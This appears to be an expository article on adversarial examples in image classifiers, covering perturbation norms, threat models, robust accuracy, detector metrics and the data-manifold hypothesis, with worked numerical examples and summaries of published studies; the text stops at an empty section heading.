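# Testing Adversarial Robustness Near the Data Manifold: Perturbation Tests, Latent Representations and Adversarial Detectors

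## What an adversarial perturbation is and what a robustness test measures

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, such as a photograph, that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The change is often too slight for a person to see. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) shows a picture of a panda that a network labels correctly and a copy that looks identical to a person but gets a wrong label. Researchers call such a copy an adversarial example. They have mostly studied image classifiers, but a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency NIST (2025) also lists attacks of this kind on speech recognition, text, video and malware filters.

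Some researchers test models by searching for perturbations that cause errors. Others build detectors meant to recognise and reject adversarial inputs. Both draw on the geometrical idea that real images fill only a thin part of the space of all possible pixel arrangements.

### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns one score for each class. The predicted label is the class with the highest score. CIFAR-10, a common test set of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually rescale these numbers to lie between 0 and 1. A classifier for CIFAR-10 is then a function f: [0,1]^D → R^K, with D = 3,072 and K = 10, and its predicted label for an image x is arg max_k f_k(x).

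A deep neural network computes these scores in stages, or layers. The first layer turns the pixel values into a new vector, the second turns that vector into another, and so on until the last layer outputs the scores. The numbers in the intermediate vectors are called activations, and the vector that a hidden layer produces for an input is the input's latent representation at that layer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wrote this vector as φ(x) for an input x. Perturbation tests usually check only the final label, while many detectors use φ(x).

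### The three conditions on an adversarial example

Take an input x that the classifier labels correctly as y, and let δ be the perturbation, a list of numbers that the attacker adds to the pixel values. The sum x + δ is an adversarial example if

1. the predicted label changes: arg max_k f_k(x + δ) ≠ y;
2. the perturbation is small: ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ‖·‖ is a norm (a measure of length) and ε is a limit fixed in advance;
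3. the true label of x + δ is still y.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, follow the common practice of writing the first two conditions as a formula and leaving the third outside it. No formula can express the third, because it concerns what the picture shows. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, state this condition as an assumption that small changes under the chosen measure do not alter the true class. *When Not to Classify* (2017), an early paper on detection, instead refers to human observers, requiring that the classifier's decision change so that it disagrees with the label they agree on.

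The assumption can fail, as *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) shows in an experiment on a simple classifier that separated handwritten 3s from 7s. The attack could change an image by 5,000 grey levels in total, or about six per pixel if spread evenly over the 784 pixels. In its plain form, it turned a 3 into an image that only weakly resembled a 7, yet the classifier reliably labelled it 7. When the researchers added a term that pulled the search towards typical 7s, the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits. A person might well hesitate to label that second image, in which case the classifier's answer is no longer clearly an error.

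The two most common norms in the literature are L2 and L-infinity. The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length of the perturbation, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. The L-infinity norm is the largest single change. An image of four grey pixels with values (0.20, 0.50, 0.50, 0.80) can show how they differ.

| Perturbation δ | L2 norm | L-infinity norm |
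|---|---|---|
| (+0.03, −0.03, +0.03, −0.03) | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| (0, +0.06, 0, 0) | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Both perturbations have the same L2 length, but an L-infinity limit of 0.03 allows only the first. The gap between the two norms widens with the number of pixels. Tests on CIFAR-10 commonly set an L-infinity limit of ε = 8/255, or eight steps on the brightness scale from 0 to 255. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values by that amount produces an L2 length of about 1.74, which is more than switching one value from fully dark to fully bright would produce. A robustness figure therefore means little unless it is reported with its norm and ε.

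### Where the problem came from

The weakness predates deep learning. NIST traces early instances to theoretical work from 1988 and to 2004 studies that demonstrated adversarial examples for the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013, Biggio et al. and Szegedy et al. independently found an effective way to construct such examples using the gradient, which gives the direction in input space in which a score changes fastest.

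Biggio and colleagues fixed a maximum distance and pushed the classifier's score as far as possible towards the wrong class. Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial examples", instead fixed the wrong label and looked for the smallest L2 change that would produce it. Both approaches are still standard ways to measure robustness. The first measures how badly a model does within a given distance, and the second measures how much an attacker must change an input before the model errs.

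Random noise does much less damage than such a search. Szegedy and colleagues found that a network still labelled 51% of images of handwritten digits correctly after heavy random noise, but none after tiny adversarial changes. The direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size, so a model that tolerates noise may still have no resistance to an attacker.

### What the attacker may change and know

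A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, what the attacker may change and by how much, and what the attacker knows. In one common threat model, any wrong label counts as success, no colour value may change by more than 8/255, and the attacker knows the complete network. In a targeted attack, the attacker needs one particular wrong label. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without one nobody can say what would refute a claim of robustness. They also expect attackers to stay within it. If a defence is said to withstand L2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack that exceeds this limit may be informative, but it does not break the defence.

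In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system, including the architecture and weights, and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no such knowledge and can at most send inputs to the model and read its outputs, which may be labels alone or labels with scores. NIST uses "gray-box" for everything in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

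Keeping a classifier's details secret offers limited protection. Biggio and colleagues also attacked filters that separate malicious PDF files from harmless ones by counting keywords. In one version, the attacker knew only the type of classifier and how it represented files. The researchers therefore trained a substitute on 100 files labelled by the original filter, a fifth as many as the original was trained on, and attacked the substitute. The resulting files evaded the original filter almost as often as files from an attacker with full knowledge. Partly for such reasons, Carlini and colleagues want evaluators to assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, as cryptographers do when they publish an algorithm and keep only the key secret. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a compelling threat model should at minimum give the attacker knowledge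 of the architecture and training algorithm, and allow queries.

The PDF case also shows how artificial the usual limits on δ are. An attacker can easily add objects to a PDF file but cannot easily remove them without corrupting it, and the file must still carry its malicious code. No norm captures these constraints. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats poorly, but defend them because a model that fails within the norm will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too, even though robustness within the norm does not imply robustness in those settings.

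### Robust accuracy, and why a failed attack proves little

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation that the threat model allows. Leaving the input unchanged is one of the allowed perturbations, so robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, but it can be much lower. Salvatore and colleagues examined a standard network that labelled 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0% at ε = 8/255.

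Testers cannot check every permitted perturbation. At that ε, each colour value can take up to 17 levels, so a single CIFAR-10 image can have up to 17^3,072 permitted variants, a number with almost 3,800 digits. Random sampling does not help much either. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. Testers therefore rely on attacks, which are algorithms that search for the most damaging perturbation.

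Attacks can only give an upper bound on robust accuracy. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly, and a first attack finds successful perturbations for 40 of those 90. Robust accuracy is then at most 50%. If a second attack succeeds on 10 of the remaining 50 images, the bound falls to 40%. Anyone can check these errors by running the classifier on the perturbed images. The 40 images on which both attacks failed may still have successful perturbations, so a third attack could lower the bound further. Establishing a lower bound requires a mathematical proof about the network.

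Published robust accuracies should be read the same way. RobustBench, a public leaderboard and library of robust classifiers, lists a 2019 CIFAR-10 model with a robust accuracy of 59.53% at ε = 8/255 under a fixed set of attacks. The model therefore has known errors on about 40% of the test images, either on the original image or on a perturbed version, and those attacks found no errors on the rest.

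A search for adversarial examples can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's robustness. When Biggio and colleagues ran their plain attack on neural networks that filtered PDF files, the networks seemed much more robust than the other classifiers. But the networks' score hardly changed over large regions of the input space, so the gradient there was close to zero, and for most malicious files the search stopped after a few steps. When the researchers added a term that pulled the search towards legitimate files, it no longer stalled, and the same networks became far easier to evade.

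This pattern has recurred since. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* demonstrated attacks on seven defences that had looked robust. A year later, Carlini and colleagues wrote that other researchers quickly show that most proposed defences are incorrect. NIST's 2025 account still describes a history of defences that pass weak tests and then fail against stronger attacks.

### The data manifold, and two meanings of "latent"

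The data manifold is a low-dimensional set, inside the much larger input space, on or near which researchers assume that natural data lie. For example, suppose a fixed camera photographs a wall clock all day in steady light. Each picture might have ten thousand pixel values, but the time determines them all. In the space of all possible pictures of that size, the clock pictures form a closed curve, because the picture changes slightly each minute and repeats after twelve hours. Almost any random change to the pixels leads off the curve, to a picture the camera would never take. Photographs of cats or trucks vary in more ways than pictures of the clock, but Salvatore and colleagues estimate only about 20 dimensions for a CIFAR-10 class, compared with 3,072 for the input space. A perturbation can move an input off the manifold or along it.

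The time on the clock is an example of a latent code, which is the set of coordinates of an input in a generative model. A generative model produces data from a few numbers. Given the time 4:10, it draws a clock showing 4:10, and given a slightly different time, it draws a slightly different clock. Testers change latent codes to make new inputs. A latent code is easy to confuse with a latent representation, which a classifier computes from an input on the way to a label. A latent representation may have hundreds or thousands of entries, and an ordinary classifier has no part that can turn it back into an image. Detectors use latent representations to assess the inputs they receive.

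### Detectors, thresholds and error rates

A detector computes a score s(x) for each input and compares it with a threshold τ. If s(x) > τ, it rejects the input as suspicious; otherwise it lets the classifier's label stand. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs that it flags wrongly. Suppose that a detector gives each of 100 ordinary and 100 adversarial inputs a low, medium or high score, with these made-up counts:

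| Score | Ordinary inputs | Adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 80 | 10 |
| Medium | 15 | 30 |
| High | 5 | 60 |

With the threshold between medium and high, the detector flags 60 adversarial and 5 ordinary inputs, which gives a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 5%. Lowering the threshold so that medium scores also count as suspicious raises these rates to 90% and 20%. The scores are the same in both cases, but a user who chooses the lower threshold accepts more false alarms.

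To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUC. It is the probability that a random adversarial input gets a more suspicious score than a random ordinary one, with ties counted as half. The table's 100 adversarial and 100 ordinary inputs form 10,000 pairs. The adversarial input has the higher score in 8,100 of them and ties in 1,550, so the AUC is (8,100 + 775)/10,000, or about 0.89. A detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and one that separates the groups perfectly has an AUC of 1. AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. Carlini and colleagues recommend drawing this curve for any defence that rejects inputs.

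An AUC of 0.89 is less reassuring than it may sound, because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. For a system that can tolerate very few false alarms, only the left edge of the ROC curve matters. Biggio and colleagues reported their results in that region. They set each PDF filter's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of legitimate files, then counted the malicious files that got through. At that setting, an attacker could nearly always get a file past the linear filter by adding as few as 5 to 10 keywords.

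The right-hand column of such a table also depends on the attacker. If the attacker targeted only the classifier (a non-adaptive attack), the true positive rate applies to that attacker. An attacker who also takes the detector into account (an adaptive attack) may produce quite different counts.

### Two questions

The study of perturbations near real data addresses two questions. The first is whether the classifier's label stays y for every allowed δ. The second is whether a detector can recognise the inputs on which the classifier fails, meaning that s(x + δ) exceeds τ when the label is wrong. Success on one does not imply success on the other. A detector could in principle catch every error of a classifier with a robust accuracy of 0%, and adding a detector with a high AUC does not make the classifier itself more robust. To defeat a system that contains both, an attacker needs a single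 perturbation that makes the label wrong and keeps the score at or below τ.

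## The data manifold and why leaving it can change a prediction

A perturbation of fixed length can point in any direction of the input space, but in most directions it has little effect on the classifier's prediction. Many researchers suspect that the directions that do change the prediction lead away from real images, into parts of the space where the classifier had no training data. If they are right, this explains why classifiers fail on some inputs and how to recognise those inputs.

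The manifold hypothesis is that natural inputs come from low-dimensional manifolds in the input space. A k-dimensional manifold is a set on which k coordinates are enough to describe the surroundings of any point, such as a curve (k = 1) or the surface of a ball (k = 2). In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) give each class c its own manifold M_c inside a D-dimensional input space, with k far smaller than D, and call the union of these manifolds the data manifold M. The codimension, D − k, is the number of independent directions that lead off the manifold. If a CIFAR-10 class had 20 dimensions, its codimension in the 3,072-dimensional input space would be 3,052.

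Photographs do not fit the strict version of the hypothesis because camera sensor noise slightly changes every pixel. Researchers therefore usually say that natural inputs lie on or near M, which requires a definition of "near".

### Near the manifold or near a sample

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell define a tube M^ε, which contains every point within distance ε of M. The tube has all D dimensions even when M has very few. In their threat model the attacker may start from any point of M, so a robust classifier must give the right label throughout the tube. But nobody knows M. Researchers have only a finite set X of images, so the obvious substitute for the tube is X^ε, the set of all points within ε of some image in X.

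This substitute is poor in high dimensions. Suppose that M is a flat two-dimensional sheet and that the images lie on a square grid just dense enough that every point of the sheet is within ε of an image. The balls around the images then cover the whole sheet, but by Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's formula they fill at most π/D of the tube around it, or about 3% when D = 100 and 0.1% when D = 3,072. Almost all of a high-dimensional tube lies at nearly the full distance ε from the sheet, and a ball reaches that far only directly above its own image. For a k-dimensional manifold and a fixed number of images, their upper bound on the share of the tube covered shrinks roughly in proportion to (D − k)^(−k/2).

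So a perturbed image can lie very close to M and still be far from every collected image. A classifier that gives the right label throughout the balls around its training images may therefore be wrong in most of the tube.

The tube also depends on the norm, and in general no single boundary is the most robust in every norm. For example, if two classes form concentric spheres, the boundary most robust to L2 changes is a third sphere halfway between them. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that the boundary most robust to L-infinity changes is a different surface, whose L2 distance from the inner sphere shrinks like 1/√D.

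### Measuring the dimension

Two estimates of k recur in this literature. The participation ratio starts from the covariance matrix of the data, whose eigenvalues λ_1, …, λ_D are the variances along perpendicular axes. It is

(λ_1 + … + λ_D)² / (λ_1² + … + λ_D²).

Eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1 give 6²/(16 + 1 + 1) = 36/18 = 2. The data vary along three axes, but the effective number of axes is two because the variance is uneven. The ratio is 1 when all the variance lies along one axis and D when the variance is the same along every axis.

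The participation ratio can overestimate or underestimate the dimension of the data. Points spread evenly around a circle, which is one-dimensional, have two equal eigenvalues and a ratio of 2. Data that vary along three axes with eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 1 have a ratio of 1.04.

The two-nearest-neighbour estimate, which Facco and colleagues published in 2017, can follow a curved manifold because it uses only distances between close samples. For each sample, let r_1 and r_2 be the distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and let ρ = r_2/r_1. On a k-dimensional manifold, the share of samples whose ratio is at most ρ is

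F(ρ) = 1 − ρ^(−k).

On a curve (k = 1), half of the samples have a ratio below 2. With k = 20, half have a ratio below 1.035, because in many dimensions the second neighbour is hardly farther away than the first. Taking logarithms gives −log(1 − F) = k log ρ, so k is the slope of a straight line fitted to the observed ratios. Salvatore and colleagues note that the method needs a number of samples exponential in k and underestimates k when there are fewer, so they treat their large estimates as lower bounds.

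They used this method to estimate about 20 dimensions for a CIFAR-10 class, but the participation ratio of the same images is only about 10. The gap suggests that k is known only to within a factor of about two.

### Approximating the manifold

To measure how far an input lies from M, a researcher needs a model of M as well as its dimension. The simplest model is the flat subspace spanned by the first k directions from principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. The researcher then uses the input's distance from this subspace as a proxy for its distance from M.

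A flat subspace cannot follow a curve. If the data form a circle, the subspace contains the circle's whole plane, so the empty centre counts as on the manifold. The method also needs many samples. A colour image of 96 by 96 pixels has 27,648 values, and a few hundred such images show no variance in nearly every direction, whatever the true distribution. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, where classes ranged from 300 to 4,364 images. To get a usable estimate, they generated at least 30,000 flipped, rotated, cropped or otherwise altered images per class, but they warn that these do not faithfully sample the true class.

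Another model of the manifold uses the flat subspace through an input's nearest neighbours in the training set. It can follow a curved manifold if the neighbours are close, but in high dimensions they often are not. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as *Adversarial Spheres*), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) drew 10,000 random points from a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions. The closest two were 1.25 apart. A plane through neighbours at that distance cuts through the inside of the sphere, so it approximates the local surface poorly.

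An autoencoder is a network that learns a curved model of the data manifold. Its encoder compresses an image into a latent code of k numbers, and its decoder turns the code back into an image. The decoder's possible outputs form a surface of at most k dimensions in the input space. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, used such surfaces for the image collections MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (large photographs). They found the directions along the surface at an image by nudging each entry of its code in turn and recording how the decoded image changed.

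The weak point is the gap between an image and its reconstruction. The table shows the average gap that Shamir and colleagues report next to the average length of an adversarial perturbation, which is calculated from their comparison of attacks.

| Data | Entries in the latent code | Image to reconstruction (L2) | Adversarial perturbation (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 2.1 | about 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 7.9 | about 0.30 |
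| ImageNet | 3,584 | 38.8 | about 0.15 |

On CIFAR-10, the model of the manifold is about 26 times as far from the image as the adversarial example. Shamir and colleagues assume that the true manifold at the image is parallel to the model at the reconstruction. That assumption may be good enough for estimating directions, but such a model is not accurate enough to determine whether an image lies within 0.3 of the manifold.

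Other generative models have similar problems. They may be unable to produce some real images, which then seem to lie off the manifold, and they may produce images that would not occur as real photographs.

### The off-manifold argument

With these terms, the suspicion at the start of the section becomes an argument in four steps:

1. Natural data vary in only a few of the directions of the input space.
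2. Training constrains the classifier only in those directions.
3. Attacks use the other directions.
4. Distance from the manifold should therefore reveal an attack.

The first step has the most support. Besides the figures for CIFAR-10, Salvatore and colleagues found participation ratios of about 20 for ImageNet classes, whose images have 150,528 values. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues enclosed the altered images of each class in the smallest box aligned with the class's principal components. For 32-by-32-pixel pictures of vegetable seeds, the box's typical side was about 0.45, where the full range of a pixel value is 1. At 96 by 96 pixels, it was about 0.05. Real classes evidently occupy a tiny part of the input space, and that part shrinks as the resolution rises.

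But "few directions" is a matter of degree. The eigenvalues of a natural CIFAR-10 class fall gradually to below one millionth, with no clear cutoff between the manifold and noise. Natural images still vary slightly in the remaining directions, and some of that variation may help predict the label.

### What training leaves open

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, offered an early account of why leaving the data manifold can change a prediction. They argue that adversarial examples arise where the decision boundary, the surface on which two classes have equal scores, lies close to the sampled data because the boundary tilts along directions in which the data hardly vary.

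In a two-pixel example, let one class lie at (−1, 0) and the other at (1, 0), so that the second pixel is always zero. The boundary x_1 = 0 separates the classes and lies at a distance of 1 from each. The boundary x_1 + 10x_2 = 0 separates them just as well, and no test on natural data can distinguish the two boundaries, because x_2 is always zero in the data. But this second boundary is only 1/√101, or about 0.1, from (−1, 0). The shortest change that reaches it is about (0.01, 0.10), almost all of it in the second pixel, which carries no information.

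In Tanay and Griffin's experiments with linear classifiers, strong regularisation, which penalises large weights, minimised vulnerability to adversarial examples. With very weak regularisation, the classifier overfitted the training data by tilting its decision boundary, and strong adversarial examples appeared.

One classifier can have a hundredth of another's error rate even though its errors are almost eighty times closer to the data. While studying a different question, Gilmer and colleagues compared two hypothetical MNIST classifiers, each of which misclassifies everything beyond a flat boundary. When the boundary cut across the direction of greatest variance, 1% of the images were errors, and the average distance from an image to the nearest error was about 6.5. When it cut across a direction of low variance, only 0.01% were errors, but the average distance was 0.084.

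Shamir and colleagues extend the idea to deep networks. In their dimpled manifold model, training first pulls the boundary close to the image manifold, a phase they call clinging. It then makes shallow dimples in the boundary so that each training image ends up on the correct side. They illustrate this with data on a horizontal sheet halfway up a cube, where the two classes alternate in a chessboard pattern. The boundary they obtained was an almost horizontal surface that stayed close to the sheet, passing just below one class and just above the other, rather than the vertical walls one might expect between the squares. A short vertical step from any data point therefore changes the predicted label.

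Their pictures come from experiments in two and three dimensions. For CIFAR-10 they could only track the average distance from test images to the boundary, which fell quickly in the first few rounds of training and then fluctuated. The distance was already small before training began, so this result is weaker evidence for a clinging phase than the pictures are.

Both accounts suggest that more data near the manifold should help, but Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show that the amount needed can be very large. They compare a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the closest training point, with an idealised form of adversarial training (training on perturbed images) that guarantees the right label only inside balls around the training points. For two parallel k-dimensional sheets, the ball-based method needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many training points to guarantee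 correct labels throughout the same tube around the sheets, a factor of about 1,000 when k = 20. The nearest-neighbour classifier needs fewer points because the region it assigns to each one stretches outwards from the manifold. The comparison is a worst case, since it lets the trained classifier behave arbitrarily outside the balls. Real networks may generalise better.

### What a network accepts far from the data

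If training constrains a classifier only near natural images, its behaviour elsewhere should have little to do with what people see. Salvatore and colleagues examined this by sampling a network's perceptual manifold for a class, which they define as the set of all inputs to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. They start from an image of uniform random noise and repeatedly change the pixels in the direction that raises the probability of the class, keeping every value between 0 and 1. They stop as soon as the probability passes 0.9.

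For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the samples looked like noise to a person and had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. The result was similar for CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The set for a caption of random letters had as many dimensions as the set for "a photo of a bedroom", more than 135,000 out of 150,528.

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, higher robust accuracy was associated with a lower dimension. Even in the most robust networks, the participation ratio was about 250, roughly 25 times that of natural images. A few classes in these networks had much lower values, such as 80 for deer in one network, and only samples from such classes looked recognisable.

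Salvatore and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples exist because these sets fill so much of the input space that every image lies close to all of them. A simple model supports this reasoning. If a set is an ellipsoid with fewer dimensions than the input space, each missing dimension adds about 1/6 to its expected squared distance from a random point. In CIFAR-10's input space, a 20-dimensional set would lie at a squared distance of about 509, nearly as far away as another random point (512). For a 3,060-dimensional set, the missing dimensions add only about 2.

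The measured dimensions of 3,060 and 250, however, describe how widely the samples scatter. In the strict sense, every perceptual manifold of a continuous classifier has all 3,072 dimensions, because an input with a probability above 0.9 is surrounded by others like it. The search starts from noise and stops at the first success, so if a slight change is enough for a network, its samples will be almost pure noise, which scatters in every direction. Salvatore and colleagues also report that sets with more dimensions lie closer to the random starting images, which is probably in part the same fact measured a second time. The relation with robust accuracy is a correlation, as nobody has yet lowered the dimension deliberately to see whether robustness improves.

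Even so, the samples show that a standard network confidently labels vast numbers of inputs that resemble nothing in its training data, as the second step of the argument predicts.

### Errors on a known manifold

The argument also depends on the classifier being reliable on the manifold itself. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on data with a known manifold, two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions with radii of 1 and 1.3. They trained a network on 50 million points to classify which sphere a point lay on, and found no errors among 20 million new points. They then searched for errors with a gradient attack that moved the point back onto its starting sphere after every step, so each error it found lay on the manifold and had an unambiguous true label.

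The attack succeeded, and the nearest error was on average only 0.18 away from a random point on the inner sphere. Gilmer and colleagues showed how this is possible with a simpler network whose boundary they could write as a formula. After the network was trained on a million points, most of its 500 coefficients lay outside the range needed for perfect accuracy. The resulting mistakes cancelled out on a typical input, but an attacker looks for the rare input on which they add up.

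Gilmer and colleagues also proved that if a classifier makes some errors on the sphere, most points must be close to one. If it misclassifies a share q of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about z/√D, where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability q. In 500 dimensions, this limit is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1%. Cutting the error rate to one in a million only doubles the limit, to 0.21. The distances measured for 60 trained networks were close to this limit.

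The sphere result shows that adversarial examples can lie on the manifold, but it is much weaker evidence about photographs. A sphere in 500 dimensions is 499-dimensional, so only one direction leads off the manifold, compared with about 3,000 for a CIFAR-10 class. When Gilmer and colleagues lowered the input dimension below 100, their attack no longer found any errors, and natural image classes seem to have only 10 to 20 dimensions. The theorem does not account for MNIST either. For a trained network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was 1.3, although the geometry of the data would allow about 6.5 at a similar error rate. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the sphere result probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

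Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's favourable result for nearest neighbours requires training points close to every part of the manifold, which no realistic sample achieves on the 500-dimensional spheres. Two random points on the outer sphere are typically 1.84 apart, but a point on the outer sphere and one on the inner sphere are typically only 1.64 apart. As *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) points out, a nearest-neighbour classifier therefore fails on the outer sphere.

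### Which directions attacks use

The third step of the argument is the claim that adversarial examples from real attacks lie off the manifold. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey of proposed explanations, did not find sufficient evidence for this. Stutz and colleagues have since measured distances from the manifold, and Shamir and colleagues have measured the directions of perturbations relative to their autoencoder surfaces.

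Shamir and colleagues split each adversarial perturbation into a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it. The table gives shares of the squared length, calculated from the length ratios they report. The last column gives the share of the change in the class scores that the part along the surface produced on its own.

| Data | Share along the surface, random vector | Share along the surface, adversarial perturbation | Share of the effect |
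|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.0% | 7.4% | 8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.2% | 3.2% | 4% |
| ImageNet | 2.4% | 3.3% | 2% |

More than 90% of each perturbation lies off the manifold, as the argument requires, but the same is true of a random vector. The perturbations had a larger off-manifold share than random vectors only on CIFAR-10, where the difference was slight. On MNIST, their off-manifold share was smaller than that of random vectors.

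A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Shamir and colleagues forced one attack to stay along the surface and another to stay perpendicular to it. The perpendicular attack needed perturbations only 1% to 3% longer than an unrestricted attack. The attack along the surface needed perturbations 3.6 times as long on MNIST, 6.2 times on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 times on ImageNet. Restricting an attack to so few directions lengthens it even when they are chosen at random. If the scores change roughly linearly near the image, confining an attack to k random directions makes it about √(D/k) times as long, which is 7 times for MNIST, 4.9 for CIFAR-10 and 6.5 for ImageNet.

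Attacks probably leave the manifold because nearly all directions lead off it. This explanation fits Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's emphasis on codimension. It gives less support to one of the dimpled manifold model's two main claims, that networks are unusually sensitive off the manifold.

Attacks along the manifold change an image in visibly different ways from attacks perpendicular to it. When Shamir and colleagues kept an attack on the manifold, it changed a plane into a bird by recolouring it and shortening its wings, while the perpendicular attack added faint noise around the object. Some changes along the manifold might even alter the true label, in which case the result is no longer an adversarial example.

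### Explanations that do not rest on the manifold

A 2019 experiment by Ilyas and colleagues challenges the view that attacks exploit directions training does not constrain. As Shamir and colleagues recount it, the researchers trained a network and used it to turn each training image into an adversarial example of another class. They then trained a new network only on these examples, labeled with their adversarial classes. For instance, a picture of a cat, imperceptibly altered so that the first network classified it as guacamole, was labeled "guacamole". Although every label looked wrong to a human, the new network correctly classified a significant fraction of the unaltered test images.

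Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the perturbations contain non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the label in natural images but that people do not notice and small changes can reverse. On this account, training does constrain the classifier in the directions that attacks use, and the classifier responds to these patterns because they helped it predict labels during training. Some of them could lie in the low-variance directions at the tail of the eigenvalues.

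Shamir and colleagues reply with a geometric interpretation. Suppose the first boundary passes just below the cats and just above the guacamole. The attack moves the cats down across it, where the network labels them "guacamole", and moves the guacamole up, where the network labels it "cat". A new boundary that separates the moved images runs between the old positions much as the first one did, so the original cats are again on the cat side. Shamir and colleagues regard the two accounts as compatible and associate non-robust features with the off-manifold directions. But Ilyas and colleagues expect adversarial training to make a network use different features, while Shamir and colleagues expect it mainly to deepen the dimples.

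Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that superposition inside the network causes adversarial examples. Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions must overlap. The overlaps do little harm in ordinary use because few features are active at once. But an attacker can slightly activate many features together, and the effects of their overlaps add up. If a target feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 80 others, raising each of those by 0.05 raises the target by 80 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.4.

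Gorton and Lewis studied small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 hidden units, and controlled superposition by changing how rarely each feature appeared in the data. Vulnerability rose with superposition, apart from one dip, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They could not manipulate superposition in a real image network, so they examined ResNet-18, an ImageNet classifier, with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features. The autoencoder reconstructed the activations of robust versions more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. A strong attack raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while a weaker attack hardly changed it. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that these measures are indirect and that other causes may contribute.

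Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on three image collections, each at four resolutions from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. They found that attacks became easier as the resolution rose, meaning that they needed a smaller mean squared change per pixel value. The number of values grows 39-fold from the lowest resolution to the highest. On the vegetable-seed images, the required mean squared change fell by a smaller factor, so the total L2 length of the perturbations grew. The networks became easier to fool with changes too faint to see, but not with changes of a fixed L2 length.

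Existing theorems do not explain the trend. Those that prove adversarial examples inevitable in high dimensions assume that each class spreads fairly evenly over the input space. For the tightly packed classes that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured, one such theorem gives only a negative lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example, which is uninformative because a probability cannot be negative. Their study leaves open whether the trend comes from the data or from the design of the networks. Still, we would expect the trend from codimension, because a sharper picture of the same seed adds many pixels but probably few new ways for seeds to differ.

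### Whether distance gives an attack away

The last step of the argument does not follow even if the first three hold. Random noise of the same length takes an image about as far off the manifold as an adversarial perturbation does. On CIFAR-10, removing the component along Shamir and colleagues' surface leaves about 98% of the length of either. Yet classifiers are far more robust to the noise. Distance alone may show that an image has changed, but it cannot distinguish an attack from harmless noise of equal size. Partly for this reason, many detectors measure distance from the training data in the classifier's latent representations instead of in pixels.

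The signal can also be too small to measure. Adding a perturbation of length 0.3 to an image changes its distance from any fixed surface by at most 0.3. Ordinary CIFAR-10 images lie 7.9 from the model of the manifold on average. The perturbation therefore changes a distance of that size by less than 4%, and the distances of ordinary images may well vary by more than that.

Distance from the manifold may be even less informative for robust classifiers. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) reports that adversarial training brings a network's adversarial examples closer to the image manifold, and that training against stronger attacks brings them closer still. The paper attributes this to adversarial training removing the boundary's tilt along low-variance directions. The remaining attacks then have to change an image in ways that natural images also vary. In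 Gilmer and colleagues' experiments on spheres, every error that the attack found lay on the manifold, and they concluded that in such a setting there is no hope of finding a property that distinguishes adversarial examples from other errors.

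## Testing predictions within a small distance of an input

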